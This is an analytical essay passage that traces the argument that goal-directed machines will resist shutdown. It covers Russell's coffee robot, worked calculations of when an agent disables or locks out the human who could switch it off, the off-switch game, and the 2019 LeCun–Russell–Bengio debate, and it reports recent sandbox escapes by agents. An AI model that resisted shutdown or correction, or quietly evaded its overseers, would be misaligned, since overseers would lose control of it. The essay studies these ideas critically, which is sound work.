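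The slogan "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" is not in that article. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which appeared in November, credits it to Russell and cites the article as the source. Russell was one of the paper's four authors, so the attribution to him is presumably right, and he may have used the line in lectures before either publication.

By the following spring, the slogan was central to his argument. In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) described how the robot considers ways it might fail to fetch the coffee, realises that someone might switch it off, and disables the switch. He told the audience that if they remembered one thing, it should be the slogan, and that they should repeat it to themselves three times a day. He also called the story "exactly the plot" of *2001*, although HAL says it is afraid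 and the coffee robot feels nothing.

In an interview Vanity Fair published that same spring, Russell said a machine "will have self-preservation even if you don't program it in". In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he points out that this makes Asimov's Third Law unnecessary, since a robot with any job already has a reason to protect itself. *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, a set of his lecture slides from 2020, reduces the argument to four lines: the robot must fetch the coffee, it can't do so if it is dead, so it must disable its off switch, and it must also taser all the other customers in Starbucks.

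Russell's claims about the argument's scope have varied. In the Vanity Fair interview he applied it to "any goal whatsoever", and in *Human Compatible* to "more or less any definite objective". The book's wording is better, because a machine whose goal is to shut itself down has no reason to resist. In a 2020 Carnegie Council interview with Woodson, Russell said that a machine with a fixed objective "would never allow itself to be switched off". That treats a reason to resist as a certainty that the machine will resist, when its choice also depends on what it would lose by resisting.

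### When it pays to disable the human

In a 2019 online exchange with other AI researchers, Russell described the robot's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions step by step to collect reward. The agent's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A human has "some probability, however small," of switching it off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the agent will necessarily press the button, and called this a simple mathematical observation.

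Filling in the details makes it possible to check. Suppose that delivering the coffee takes *k* steps and earns a reward of 1. With probability *p*, the human switches the robot off before it arrives, and it earns nothing. Disabling the human first removes this risk but takes one extra step. As is usual in such models, the robot discounts future reward, so that each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by *g*, a number no greater than 1. The robot's two options are then worth:

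- going straight for the coffee: (1 − *p*)*g*<sup>*k*</sup>
- disabling the human first: *g*<sup>*k*+1</sup>

Dividing both by *g*<sup>*k*</sup> shows that the robot disables the human only if *g* > 1 − *p*. The length of the trip drops out. If the risk of shutdown is 1%, the dividing line is at *g* = 0.99, and two robots on either side of it behave differently. For a trip of ten steps, the figures are:

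| Discount per step (*g*) | Going straight | Disabling the human first | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.989 | Disable the human |
| 0.95 | 0.593 | 0.569 | Go straight |

The second robot leaves the human alone even though its only goal is coffee, because removing a 1% risk is not worth one step of delay to it. Russell's "however small" is therefore correct only if disabling the human takes no time or delay doesn't reduce the value of the coffee. Otherwise, some risks are too small to be worth removing. Even the patient robot, with *g* = 0.999, would spend ten steps removing a 1% risk but not eleven.

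The correction is less reassuring when the robot's job is long. Suppose the human has a 1% chance of switching the robot off at every step, including the step it would spend on disabling her. The impatient robot, with *g* = 0.95, still goes straight for the coffee if the trip takes six steps or fewer, but disables her first if it takes seven or more. On a ten-step trip, disabling her is worth 0.563 and going straight is worth 0.541. A machine that runs a power grid for years would face many more chances of being switched off than a robot fetching coffee, so it would gain much more from removing the risk.

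So the model proves a narrower claim than Russell's wording suggests. For some harmless-looking goals, a perfect planner would attack a person even if it had no survival instinct. That is enough to refute the critics, mentioned by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who hold that a machine will resist being switched off only if someone programs it to preserve itself.

Russell's model doesn't show how many real machines resemble the coffee robot, because he built three convenient assumptions into it. The robot knows that the human might switch it off, it has a button that reliably stops her, and nothing except coffee affects its reward. Existing chess programs don't know that a human might switch them off, but Russell told Woodson that smarter ones would think of ways to win besides making moves, such as bribing the referee.

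A designer could change the third fact by subtracting points for harming people. If delay carries no penalty and disabling the human carries a penalty of *c*, the robot disables her only when *p* is greater than *c*. A penalty of half the value of the coffee would protect her unless she were more likely than not to switch the robot off. Russell answers that designers will never manage to list everything that matters. In *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, a set of slides from 2014 or shortly after, he warned that if designers leave out some elements of human values, the machine's best policy often pushes those elements to extremes. A robot with a penalty for disabling people might lock the door instead.

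### A robot that is unsure of its goal

*The Off-Switch Game* shows which premise makes the coffee robot dangerous. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote it with Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell. It takes up a problem from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares of MIRI, Yudkowsky and two others. Soares and his co-authors had tried to adjust a robot's goal so that it would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues, that approach at best produced a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

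Their own game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot has a plan in mind and moves first. It can carry out the plan at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or tell her about the plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off. Unlike the coffee robot, this robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, and it does not know for sure what that is.

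Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the plan being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human will let a good plan go ahead and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does best by leaving its off switch alone, because the human will use it only to prevent losses that the robot is also trying to avoid. Russell works through a similar case in *Human Compatible*, where the plan's value could be anything from −40 to +60. Acting at once is worth 10 on average and waiting is worth 18.

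Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. They compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has negative value to someone who uses it rationally. Here, the robot learns from the human's choice whether the plan is good or bad.

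If the robot is certain that the plan is worth +10, it expects +10 from acting at once and the same from waiting for a rational human, who will approve the plan. It therefore has no reason either to disable the switch or to keep it. If there is any chance that the human might press the switch by mistake, acting alone becomes the better choice.

The robot has a reason to defer only if it is unsure what is good for the human and her decision is evidence about it. The paper also considers a human who presses the switch at random, regardless of whether the plan is good. If she lets half of all plans go ahead, waiting is worth only half of 2, or 1, and the robot should bypass her even though it is as unsure as before. She is then like lightning, which might also stop the robot but carries no information about the plan.

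The coffee robot is certain that fetching coffee is all that matters, so it can't learn otherwise from anything the human does, and it treats her hand on the switch merely as a hazard. Its certainty about this fixed goal makes it resist being switched off. Russell's slogan emphasizes being dead, but the robot in the off-switch game can't achieve anything when it is dead either, and it still lets the human switch it off.

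Russell thinks that AI researchers built this premise into their field. He calls it the standard model, in which people supply an objective and the machine achieves it. He proposed replacing it with three principles, which Scientific American published: the machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it is initially uncertain what they are, and it learns about them by observing human choices. Russell therefore used the coffee robot to argue that people should stop building machines in the usual way, whereas Omohundro used the drives to predict what most advanced systems would do.

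### When the human makes mistakes

People often press the wrong button, so a robot that defers to them will sometimes give up a good plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board, where offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible. After Russell's TED talk, the host, Chris Anderson, asked why designers should not hardwire robots to comply whenever a person tries to switch them off. Russell called that "a terrible idea" and made the same point, using a five-year-old as his example.

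Human error is easy to add to the example. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*e*, and it beats acting at once as long as she is wrong less than 40% of the time. A more confident robot is less patient with her:

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if she never errs | Waiting, if she errs 10% of the time | Robot's best choice if she errs 10% of the time |
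|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | Wait |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | Act at once |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | Act at once |

In this example, a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses, so a robot that favours its plan waits for the human only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 100% confident in its plan will not wait for any human who might be wrong.

The paper has a more realistic model of error, in which the human is more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake. The robot's belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Its incentive to wait, compared with its best alternative, comes to:

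Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here *π* is the probability that the human lets the plan go ahead, and E[*π*′] is the average rate at which this probability rises as the plan gets better for her. *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and her choices track her interests closely. If her choices do not track her interests at all, the first term is zero and the robot should not wait.

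Later work supports the same conclusion. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a tradeoff in which a robot that is too certain, and knows the human to be irrational, has less incentive to let her switch it off, while a robot that is too uncertain keeps asking her and is not much use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who communicates her preferences to a robot that estimates them by machine learning. If she is not fully rational, the robot must be uncertain or it will disable its off switch. The proof shows only that uncertainty is necessary, so an uncertain robot might still disable it.

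In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. Adding more uncertainty made the robot more likely to wait but less valuable to the human, and the loss was greater when it had more plans to choose from.

A harder problem is that the robot is supposed to learn. After years of watching people, it will be more certain of what they want, and a robot that is 95% confident overrides a person who is wrong one time in ten. Russell told Anderson that the robot would become more certain only as it became more correct. If so, it will override people mainly when they are mistaken, which is what the toddler's parents would want. But a robot with a faulty picture of human values could be just as confident and would apply the same rule. The paper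 acknowledges that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct" and proposes that designers represent the uncertainty accurately, which requires them to know how wrong the robot might be.

The game also has only two moves and leaves out anything the robot might do to influence the human's decision, such as making a bad plan sound attractive. The paper leaves that question, and the drawbacks of disabling the switch, to future work. The game therefore doesn't show that Russell's remedy would work in a real machine, but it does show that the coffee robot resists because of how its designers defined its goal, so not every capable agent need resist.

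### What Russell had read

Russell wrote about the prospect of success in AI long before Omohundro's paper. In the mid-1990s, he and Peter Norvig published the first edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which ends with the question "What if you succeed?" The question comes from David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which a young man confuses a panel of literary theorists by asking what would follow if they were right. In *Professor Stuart Russell's talk*, a report on a May 2015 lecture in Cambridge, Chace writes that Russell had thought about the question for over twenty years.

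Russell told the charity evaluator GiveWell that he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s and came away with the impression that most people in the field did not want to discuss the long-term effects of major advances. He was still raising the subject in August 2013, when he chaired a panel at a leading AI conference. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, one of the speakers, gives the panel's title as "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013).

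This is good evidence that Russell's concern was his own, but not that he had worked out instrumental convergence. The textbook passage, which he later reproduced in his slides, mentions the futurists Edward Fredkin and Hans Moravec, who suggested that humanity's survival might matter less once it had created something more intelligent. The passage does not explain why a machine with an ordinary goal would avoid being switched off.

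That explanation first appeared in the textbook's third edition, at the end of 2009. The edition's section on the risks of AI reports Omohundro's suggestion that even an innocuous chess program could endanger society, then immediately turns to Minsky's machine and the Riemann hypothesis. It also cites Yudkowsky on how to design a friendly AI. Norvig may have added these references, since he and Omohundro had both spoken at the 2007 Singularity Summit. But Russell was a co-author, so a summary of Omohundro's argument appeared under his name more than six years before he published the coffee robot.

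By 2014 Russell himself was crediting the argument to others. The notes in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) refer to the "paperclip argument" in Bostrom's work and list Bostrom among four people GiveWell should talk to next. GiveWell wrote the notes, so the phrasing may not be Russell's. That November, Russell joined a debate about "the myth of AI" on Edge, a website where scientists publish short essays. He wrote that a sufficiently capable system would prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources to succeed at its task. Russell was also advising the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge at the time. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) reported that he contrasted the many unconvincing arguments about AI with the more substantial ones from Omohundro and others.

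Russell added the coffee line to an existing lecture slide. In the slides for *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, one headed "Instrumental goals" says that an agent with any primary goal improves its odds of success by ensuring its "continued existence and goal integrity" and by acquiring resources. "Goal integrity" resembles Bostrom's term "goal-content integrity". Another slide illustrates the danger with machines told to calculate pi, make paper clips or cure cancer, and the first two examples also appear in Bostrom's 2012 paper. None of the slides mentions coffee. In January 2017 Russell (2017) showed almost the same "Instrumental goals" slide at a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced technology. He had removed goal integrity and added "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" in brackets after the line about maintaining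 one's own existence.

The coffee came from another part of Russell's work, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what someone values by watching what they do. In his answer to Edge's annual question for 2015, a domestic robot watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns something about when coffee is desirable. The example doesn't involve switching the robot off. Earlier in the same answer, Russell says that Omohundro, Bostrom and others have explained how capable machines with the wrong values could cause serious problems, and perhaps end the human species.

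Russell doesn't say where the coffee example came from in the article, the talk or the book. The most likely explanation is that he took a robot he already used to explain how machines learn values and used it to illustrate the argument he had been crediting to Omohundro and Bostrom. The 2016 article uses coffee for both purposes. Near the beginning, the robot disables its off switch, and later another robot learns the value of coffee from someone's morning routine.

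Russell's popular versions could easily mislead people about his sources. The Scientific American article names Wiener but not Omohundro or Bostrom. In the TED talk, Russell quotes Turing and Wiener and retells the story of King Midas. In the slides for *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019), the coffee line appears directly below Wiener and Midas. Yet Wiener never argued that a purpose would lead a machine to protect itself. Magazine articles and talks seldom give full references, so there is no reason to think Russell was hiding anything. *The Off-Switch Game* cites Omohundro for self-preservation as an instrumental goal and introduces the coffee line two sentences later. *Human Compatible* discusses Wiener, Good and Bostrom, and its notes cite Omohundro's paper.

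Russell also had plenty of personal contact with the people who had made the argument before him. He endorsed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, and the fourth edition of his textbook, in 2020, names the book among the reasons for growing concern about AI. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, called Russell one of Bostrom's most vocal supporters in AI. In June 2015 Russell appeared with Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, on a panel about whether superintelligent computers were a threat. *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* (Krakovna, 2015) lists Russell as a board member and grant recipient of the Future of Life Institute. MIRI's website carries slides from a 2016 talk by Russell and from an early presentation of the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell's *The Off Switch*. That presentation takes its definition of "corrigible",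 meaning willing to accept correction, from the 2015 paper by Soares and his co-authors.

### Restatement or own route?

Russell's coffee robot is a new example of an argument he learned from others. His textbook cited Omohundro in 2009. In 2014 he credited Omohundro and Bostrom, and his slides shared details with Bostrom's paper that the argument does not require. He later added the coffee example to illustrate a point already on the slide.

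There is some support for the grade "own route after exposure". Russell had worried since the 1990s about what would happen if AI succeeded, and his textbook taught students to think of an intelligent agent as one that maximises expected utility. Someone with that background could work out in a few minutes that a robot with a goal has a reason to disable its off switch. But Omohundro started from expected utility too, so Russell's premises don't point to a separate derivation, and in his early writing Russell raised the question without giving this answer. A lecture or note from before 2008 in which he derived self-preservation from an ordinary goal would change the grade, but none is known.

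The grade applies only to the argument that a fixed goal leads to self-preservation. The off-switch game is original work, and so is Russell's case for building machines that are unsure of their goals, which later influenced Yoshua Bengio. Russell did not discover the self-preservation argument independently, so his agreement should not count as full independent confirmation. But he and his colleagues expressed the argument mathematically and found conditions under which it fails, and he still thinks the danger is real for machines built in the usual way. His endorsement therefore deserves more weight than that of someone who had only read Bostrom and been persuaded.

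## Why did Yann LeCun and Tony Zador reject the argument in 2019?

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a co-winner of the 2018 Turing Award, agreed that a robot whose only objective was to fetch coffee might protect itself. But he denied that anyone competent would build such a robot, and he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador thought people could stop it if someone did.

LeCun and Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* on Scientific American's blog network on 26 September 2019. LeCun posted it on Facebook, where Russell, Bengio and several others argued with him and Zador in the comments. A LessWrong user made a lightly corrected transcript of the thread, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. It is the best record of prominent researchers from outside the rationalist community debating the argument with each other.

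### Horns, elephants and evolution

Zador and LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together among our primate ancestors. Intelligence is a means to a goal and doesn't supply the goal. It doesn't create a drive for domination any more "than horns do". Female Asian elephants are clever and cooperate without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. To Zador and LeCun, this suggests that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct. According to *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on natural selection and AI, optimists conclude from this that intelligent beings that evolved in a distant galaxy might threaten us, but machines we build would not.

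LeCun and Zador's point about evolution deals with only one of the reasons a machine might protect itself. Yudkowsky had accepted in 2001 that selfishness is an evolved trait, but still expected self-preservation to arise as a subgoal. Elliot Olds, the first commenter in the thread, raised the same problem. He said that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because being shut down would interfere with that goal, and that he had never seen LeCun address this. Russell then described the coffee robot, and Bengio asked LeCun to respond.

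### Who would leave out the brakes?

LeCun first argued that the robot's motive to protect itself is temporary. Once it has brought the coffee, "its self-preservation instinct disappears" and you can turn it off. Nobody in the thread answered this, and for a single cup of coffee he is right. But the robot in Russell's example attacks before it delivers the coffee, and many jobs have no end. Olds's trading program can always make more money, and a robot that fetches coffee every morning has a reason to stay on overnight if its goal includes the next day's coffee.

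LeCun mainly objected that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards. He wrote that cars without brakes would kill people too, but that there is no reason to leave out the brakes. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, agreed that it would be odd to build a robot able to kill people without teaching it that coffee isn't worth a life. Richard Mallah replied that there are too many such caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. Russell answered that people build machines with the wrong objectives "all the time", such as social media systems that choose content to maximise clicks.

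A month later, the LessWrong post *Fetch The Coffee!* gave LeCun's objection a better argument than he had given it himself. It argued that the worrying robot is one that can carry out almost any spoken request, not one that can only fetch coffee because engineers programmed every step. To fetch coffee, the more general robot must work out whose coffee to bring, how much, and that it should not freeze the coffee to avoid spills. It would be strange for the robot to get all of that right and then decide that killing someone on the way is fine. On this view, a generally intelligent machine might have some safeguards without anyone adding them, because it would use the same understanding to avoid murder as to avoid freezing the coffee.

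One commenter replied that such a robot would understand what people mean by "fetch the coffee" without having that as its goal. Its goal would be something its designers had written down, such as satisfying requests, and it might fetch coffee perfectly while breeding a new race of beings that constantly make easy requests. The example is far-fetched, but the distinction is sound, because understanding what people want is an ability, and the argument for instrumental convergence concerns what the machine does with its abilities. The post still weakens Russell's claim that the matter is trivial, because his simple model shows what follows from a bad objective but not how often a machine that understands ordinary speech would end up with one.

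### Correcting the objective later

LeCun also thought that people could fix a machine's objective after it was running. Societies already shape people through education and law, and corporations through regulation. He expected machines to be much easier to shape, since we can "physically modify their firmware". He wanted part of every autonomous machine's objective to be trainable, so that its handlers could teach it to behave. He gave the example of his employer, Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier.

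Russell said this supported his point, since Facebook had needed to change the objective only because it was wrong. The platform wasn't very clever, but it reached billions of people. He also compared fossil-fuel corporations to machines with a fixed objective, profit, and wrote that they had anticipated global warming five decades earlier and outwitted the rest of humanity. Bengio worried that people would have less time to react as agents improved, because smarter agents find it easier to exploit a flaw in their objective and more powerful ones do more damage.

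Bengio touched on a further problem when he wrote that a very intelligent system might "foil our attempts" to give it a safe objective. To a robot that wants only to deliver coffee, a human who is about to change its goal to tea is as much of a threat as one who is about to switch it off, because either way no coffee arrives. In the model of the coffee robot, the chance that she will change its goal therefore adds to *p*, the probability that she stops it. The easier LeCun makes it for her to correct the robot, the more the robot gains by disabling her first. The off-switch game avoids this only because its robot is unsure of its goal and can learn from the correction.

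LeCun next claimed that instrumental goals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". He asked why, if that were wrong, solitary animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate each other. The example doesn't settle much, because an orangutan that lives alone would gain little by ruling others, so the instrumental argument doesn't predict that it will try. When there is something to gain, as when males compete for females, they do sometimes fight, according to LeCun and Zador's own article.

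An instrumental goal can also be as strong as the goal it serves. Money is useful mainly for what it buys, yet people work for decades to earn it. LeCun himself relied on instrumental goals when he explained that laws work because people adopt the subgoal "don't steal" to avoid punishment. He considered this a roundabout method that people need only because they cannot rewrite each other's objectives directly.

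### Machines that police other machines

LeCun also proposed other defences in case the safeguards failed. He argued that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent human. A second machine designed only to neutralise the first would "win every time" with similar computing resources, he said, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

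Russell called these ideas "frankly terrifying" and supposed that the National Rifle Association would approve. Bengio took him to mean that defensive robots could also have faulty objectives, and would be armed. LeCun answered that the robots would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over other AI systems.

That limit would not remove the problem. A police machine can't catch rogue machines when it is off, so it has its own reason to avoid shutdown. LeCun's condition about similar computing resources is also hard to guarantee because, under the argument, acquiring more computing power is one of the first things a rogue machine would do.

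Later in the thread he suggested that equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives for the ones we worry about. He compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network, the generator, produces fake images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio, who had helped invent these networks, was not reassured. He said that discriminators tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed one ends up producing the same kind of output repeatedly. He concluded that teaching machines moral objectives would take much more research.

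### A robot that expects retaliation

Zador questioned whether killing the human would be the robot's best plan. Unless the robot is all-powerful, he argued, people might retaliate or build protector robots at least as well armed. If it is all-powerful, it has endless other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its off switch. He guessed that the scenarios in which killing everyone is the best plan are "close to a set of measure 0", meaning almost none of them.

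His objection is easy to add to the model of the coffee robot. As before, the human switches the robot off with probability *p*, disabling her takes one extra step, and each step of delay multiplies the value of the coffee by *g*. Now let *r* be the probability that someone stops the robot in retaliation before it can deliver the coffee. Leaving out the length of the trip, which affects both options equally, they are worth:

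- going straight for the coffee: 1 − *p*
- disabling the human first: *g*(1 − *r*)

Disabling her is worthwhile only if *g*(1 − *r*) > 1 − *p*. The table shows how much risk of retaliation a patient robot and an impatient one would accept.

| Chance that the human switches the robot off (*p*) | Disabling her pays if *r* is below (*g* = 0.999) | Disabling her pays if *r* is below (*g* = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
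| 1% | 0.9% | Never pays |
| 10% | 9.9% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 49.9% | 47.4% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 89.5% |

The first row supports Zador, because even a small chance of punishment protects a human who is unlikely to interfere. Russell's claim that the robot will necessarily attack, however small the risk of shutdown, doesn't hold here because his model didn't include retaliation. In ordinary life, people rarely switch off a machine halfway through a job and police investigate killings, so a coffee robot would usually do better to leave people alone.

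The last row supports Russell. When people are determined to switch the robot off, it has so little to lose that it would accept almost a 90% chance of retaliation. People are most likely to be that determined when they have noticed something wrong with it. Long jobs also make the robot accept more risk. If the human has a 1% chance of switching the robot off at each step of a 100-step job, including the step it would use to disable her, the patient robot would attack her unless the risk of retaliation was above 63%.

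The risk of retaliation, which Zador raised as an objection, makes murder less likely but doesn't make the robot any easier to control, because it also gives the robot a reason to choose a method that nobody will punish. Suppose that *p* is 10%, *g* is 0.999, and the risk of retaliation is 50% for attacking the human and 1% for quietly locking the door. Attacking is then worth 0.50, going straight 0.90, and locking the door 0.99. Russell gave much the same answer to the force field, saying that a robot nobody can ever switch off is "one of the things we are trying to avoid".

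The safeguards LeCun wanted would work better than retaliation when the robot expects to go undetected. If its objective includes a penalty for harming people, that penalty counts against a harmful plan even when no one would find out. Retaliation deters the robot only if it expects to be caught, and a more capable robot will be harder to catch.

Disabling the human is the best plan in the model as Russell defined it, and Russell complained that Zador was changing the model, like someone changing the numbers in a sum. Zador accepted that the plan was correct but thought it was not a natural solution, and compared it to solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with 642 and −638.

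### Bengio's summary and Turner's criticism

Bengio, acting as a mediator, wrote after the first rounds that the dispute came down to whether people can handle "the value misalignment problem", the gap between the objectives they give machines and what they really want. He was not certain that they could, but thought it reasonable to expect that they would in the future. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell was not, because the remaining 0.1% might be the end of humanity.

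Bengio's position was between theirs. He found it hard to deny completely that an AI might one day outwit its designers, but he did not expect this soon. He liked Russell's proposal to make machines uncertain about their objectives, though he thought the real problem was "quite different from the terminator scenarios" in the media. He was more concerned that a person or company might use AI to gain too much power, which would not require superintelligence. Bengio (2026) has since written that for a long time he "minimized the arguments of some of my colleagues" about safety.

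Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student trying to prove mathematically that instrumental convergence occurs, was frustrated by the thread. In a later review, he described the debate as badly confused and doubted that it had changed anyone's mind. He thought LeCun and Zador had a good point when they asked why the objective that people choose must reward seeking power. But he thought both sides had failed to discuss the right question, which was how likely it is, given a particular environment and our beliefs about the objectives a machine might have, that seeking power is the best plan or that training will teach the machine to seek it.

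Turner's criticism explains why the two sides did not answer each other's claims. Russell proved that there is an environment and an objective for which the robot attacks, while LeCun claimed that sensible designers would not choose that objective, and they can both be right. Zador's remark about measure 0 did address how common the dangerous cases are, but he offered no calculation, and he counted only cases in which the machine kills all humans, not those in which it gets its way by gentler means.

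### LeCun's position in 2026

Near the end of the thread, LeCun objected that the debate was premature. He wrote that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. Engineers trained systems in advance to optimise an objective, and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to it. Until someone had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he argued, the debate was like arguing about "the sex of angels". Russell replied that we don't need to know how a future system will achieve its objective to see that a wrong objective would be a problem.

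The timing objection is now much weaker. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, LeCun said everybody in AI was now talking about agentic systems, meaning ones that can act in the world. He complained that almost none of them can predict the outcome of their actions, which "might be dangerous". The machines he wants to build could make such predictions. They would fit the argument for instrumental convergence better than the agents he was criticising, because the argument applies to machines that foresee the consequences of being switched off.

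In February 2026 LeCun and Bengio disagreed about whether AI should have goals at all. Bengio presented his alternative, Scientist AI, at a Montreal workshop on 5 February where LeCun also spoke. According to an attendee's notes, *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), Bengio argued that the surest way to build a machine with no bad intentions is to build one with no intentions. It would predict events, as the laws of physics do, without preferring any outcome. Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) records him making the same case in Delhi later that month.

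LeCun would keep the machine's goals and limit what it can do to reach them. He had explained in an earlier interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, that engineers would hard-wire guardrails so that the system "by construction" cannot produce an output that breaks them. He thought designing guardrails would be about as hard as designing laws for people. Hard-wired guardrails are stricter than the safeguard terms he described in 2019, since no amount of coffee could outweigh a hard limit. But they still protect people only from the actions they cover, so Mallah's point about the number of caveats applies to them too.

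LeCun's disagreement with Bengio may be narrower than it looks. Bengio told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that he could have communicated his proposal better and had put a lot of emphasis on predictors that are not agents. The Montreal notes describe Scientist AI as a safe component for building agents. Both men therefore expect machines that act. Bengio wants to start with a part that has no goals, so the first step of the argument doesn't apply to it, whereas LeCun relies on guardrails to outweigh any reason the machine has to resist.

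LeCun has not become more worried. In October 2026, Fortune asked him about a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their limits, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them. Eleven days later in Seoul, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets (Park Ji-eun, iNews24, 2026).

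LeCun's explanation of the incidents is hard to reconcile with what he said in 2019. Russell's robot also does exactly what its designers asked, and that is why it is dangerous. LeCun had trusted that nobody clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would be foolish enough to leave out the safeguards. By his own account, one of the world's leading AI companies has now built very capable agents and contained them badly. The failures may have been "totally preventable", as he says, but in 2019 he was predicting that competent people would prevent them.

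### Exposure without agreement

LeCun thought the argument would matter only in "a fantasy world" where people could design superintelligent machines but gave them moronic objectives. He had met the argument long before the thread. Russell complained in his 2017 Vanity Fair interview that people had explained it to LeCun "in very simple terms". In the thread, LeCun was the only participant to call it "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's name for it, and he paraphrased the coffee slogan from memory. The suggestion that he had failed to understand the argument annoyed him.

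LeCun's case shows that an expert can know the argument, and know people who believe it, without accepting it. If Hinton and Bengio agreed because of the people they knew, we need to explain why the same influence didn't persuade LeCun. But he is only one case, and he had reasons to resist. He had already taken a public position, and he worked for a company whose products Russell was using as examples of bad objectives.

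LeCun's dissent also provides some support for the argument. He had the expertise to find a mistake in its central step, the reasoning from a fixed goal to self-preservation, and good reason to point one out. Instead he disputed how strong the resulting motive would be, how long it would last, and whether anyone would build a machine that had it. Because he examined the argument as an opponent and did not dispute that step, his response is better evidence for it than a supporter's agreement would be.

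The thread shows that by September 2019 at the latest, Bengio had read the argument in Russell's words, seen Russell attribute it to "Omohundro and others", and summarised it himself. Nothing he wrote about self-preservation after that can count as a separate derivation. Hinton took no part in the exchange.

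## How does Geoffrey Hinton get from subgoals to control?

Geoffrey Hinton argues that a capable machine will try to gain control because control helps with almost any goal people could give it. He began saying this in public in May 2023, when he left Google, partly to speak freely about the dangers of AI. By then he had worked on neural networks for about half a century.

His argument has four steps:

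1. People give a machine a goal.
2. To be of much use, the machine must work out subgoals for itself, as a traveller who wants to reach Europe works out that she must first get to an airport.
3. One subgoal, gaining control, helps with almost every goal.
4. A clever enough machine will realise this and try to gain control.

"Subgoal" is Hinton's word for an instrumental goal, and the third step is the claim of instrumental convergence.

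### The argument from 2023 to 2026

Hinton explained his reasoning at the EmTech Digital conference on 3 May 2023. In MIT Technology Review's transcript of the talk, *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, the interviewer objected that it wasn't clear why smart machines would have motives of their own. Hinton called this a very good point. He said that people evolved to have built-in goals, such as avoiding pain, eating and reproducing, and that it matters that they can't turn those goals off. He gave the example of the Shakers, a religious group who didn't believe in sex and have all but died out.

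Hinton went on to say that digital intelligences did not evolve, so they have no such goals, and that if people can put the right ones in, "maybe it'll all be okay". LeCun and Zador's 2019 argument had stopped at about this point. Hinton worried that someone would give machines the ability to create their own subgoals. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton expected such a machine to realise very quickly that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", since it helps to achieve other goals.

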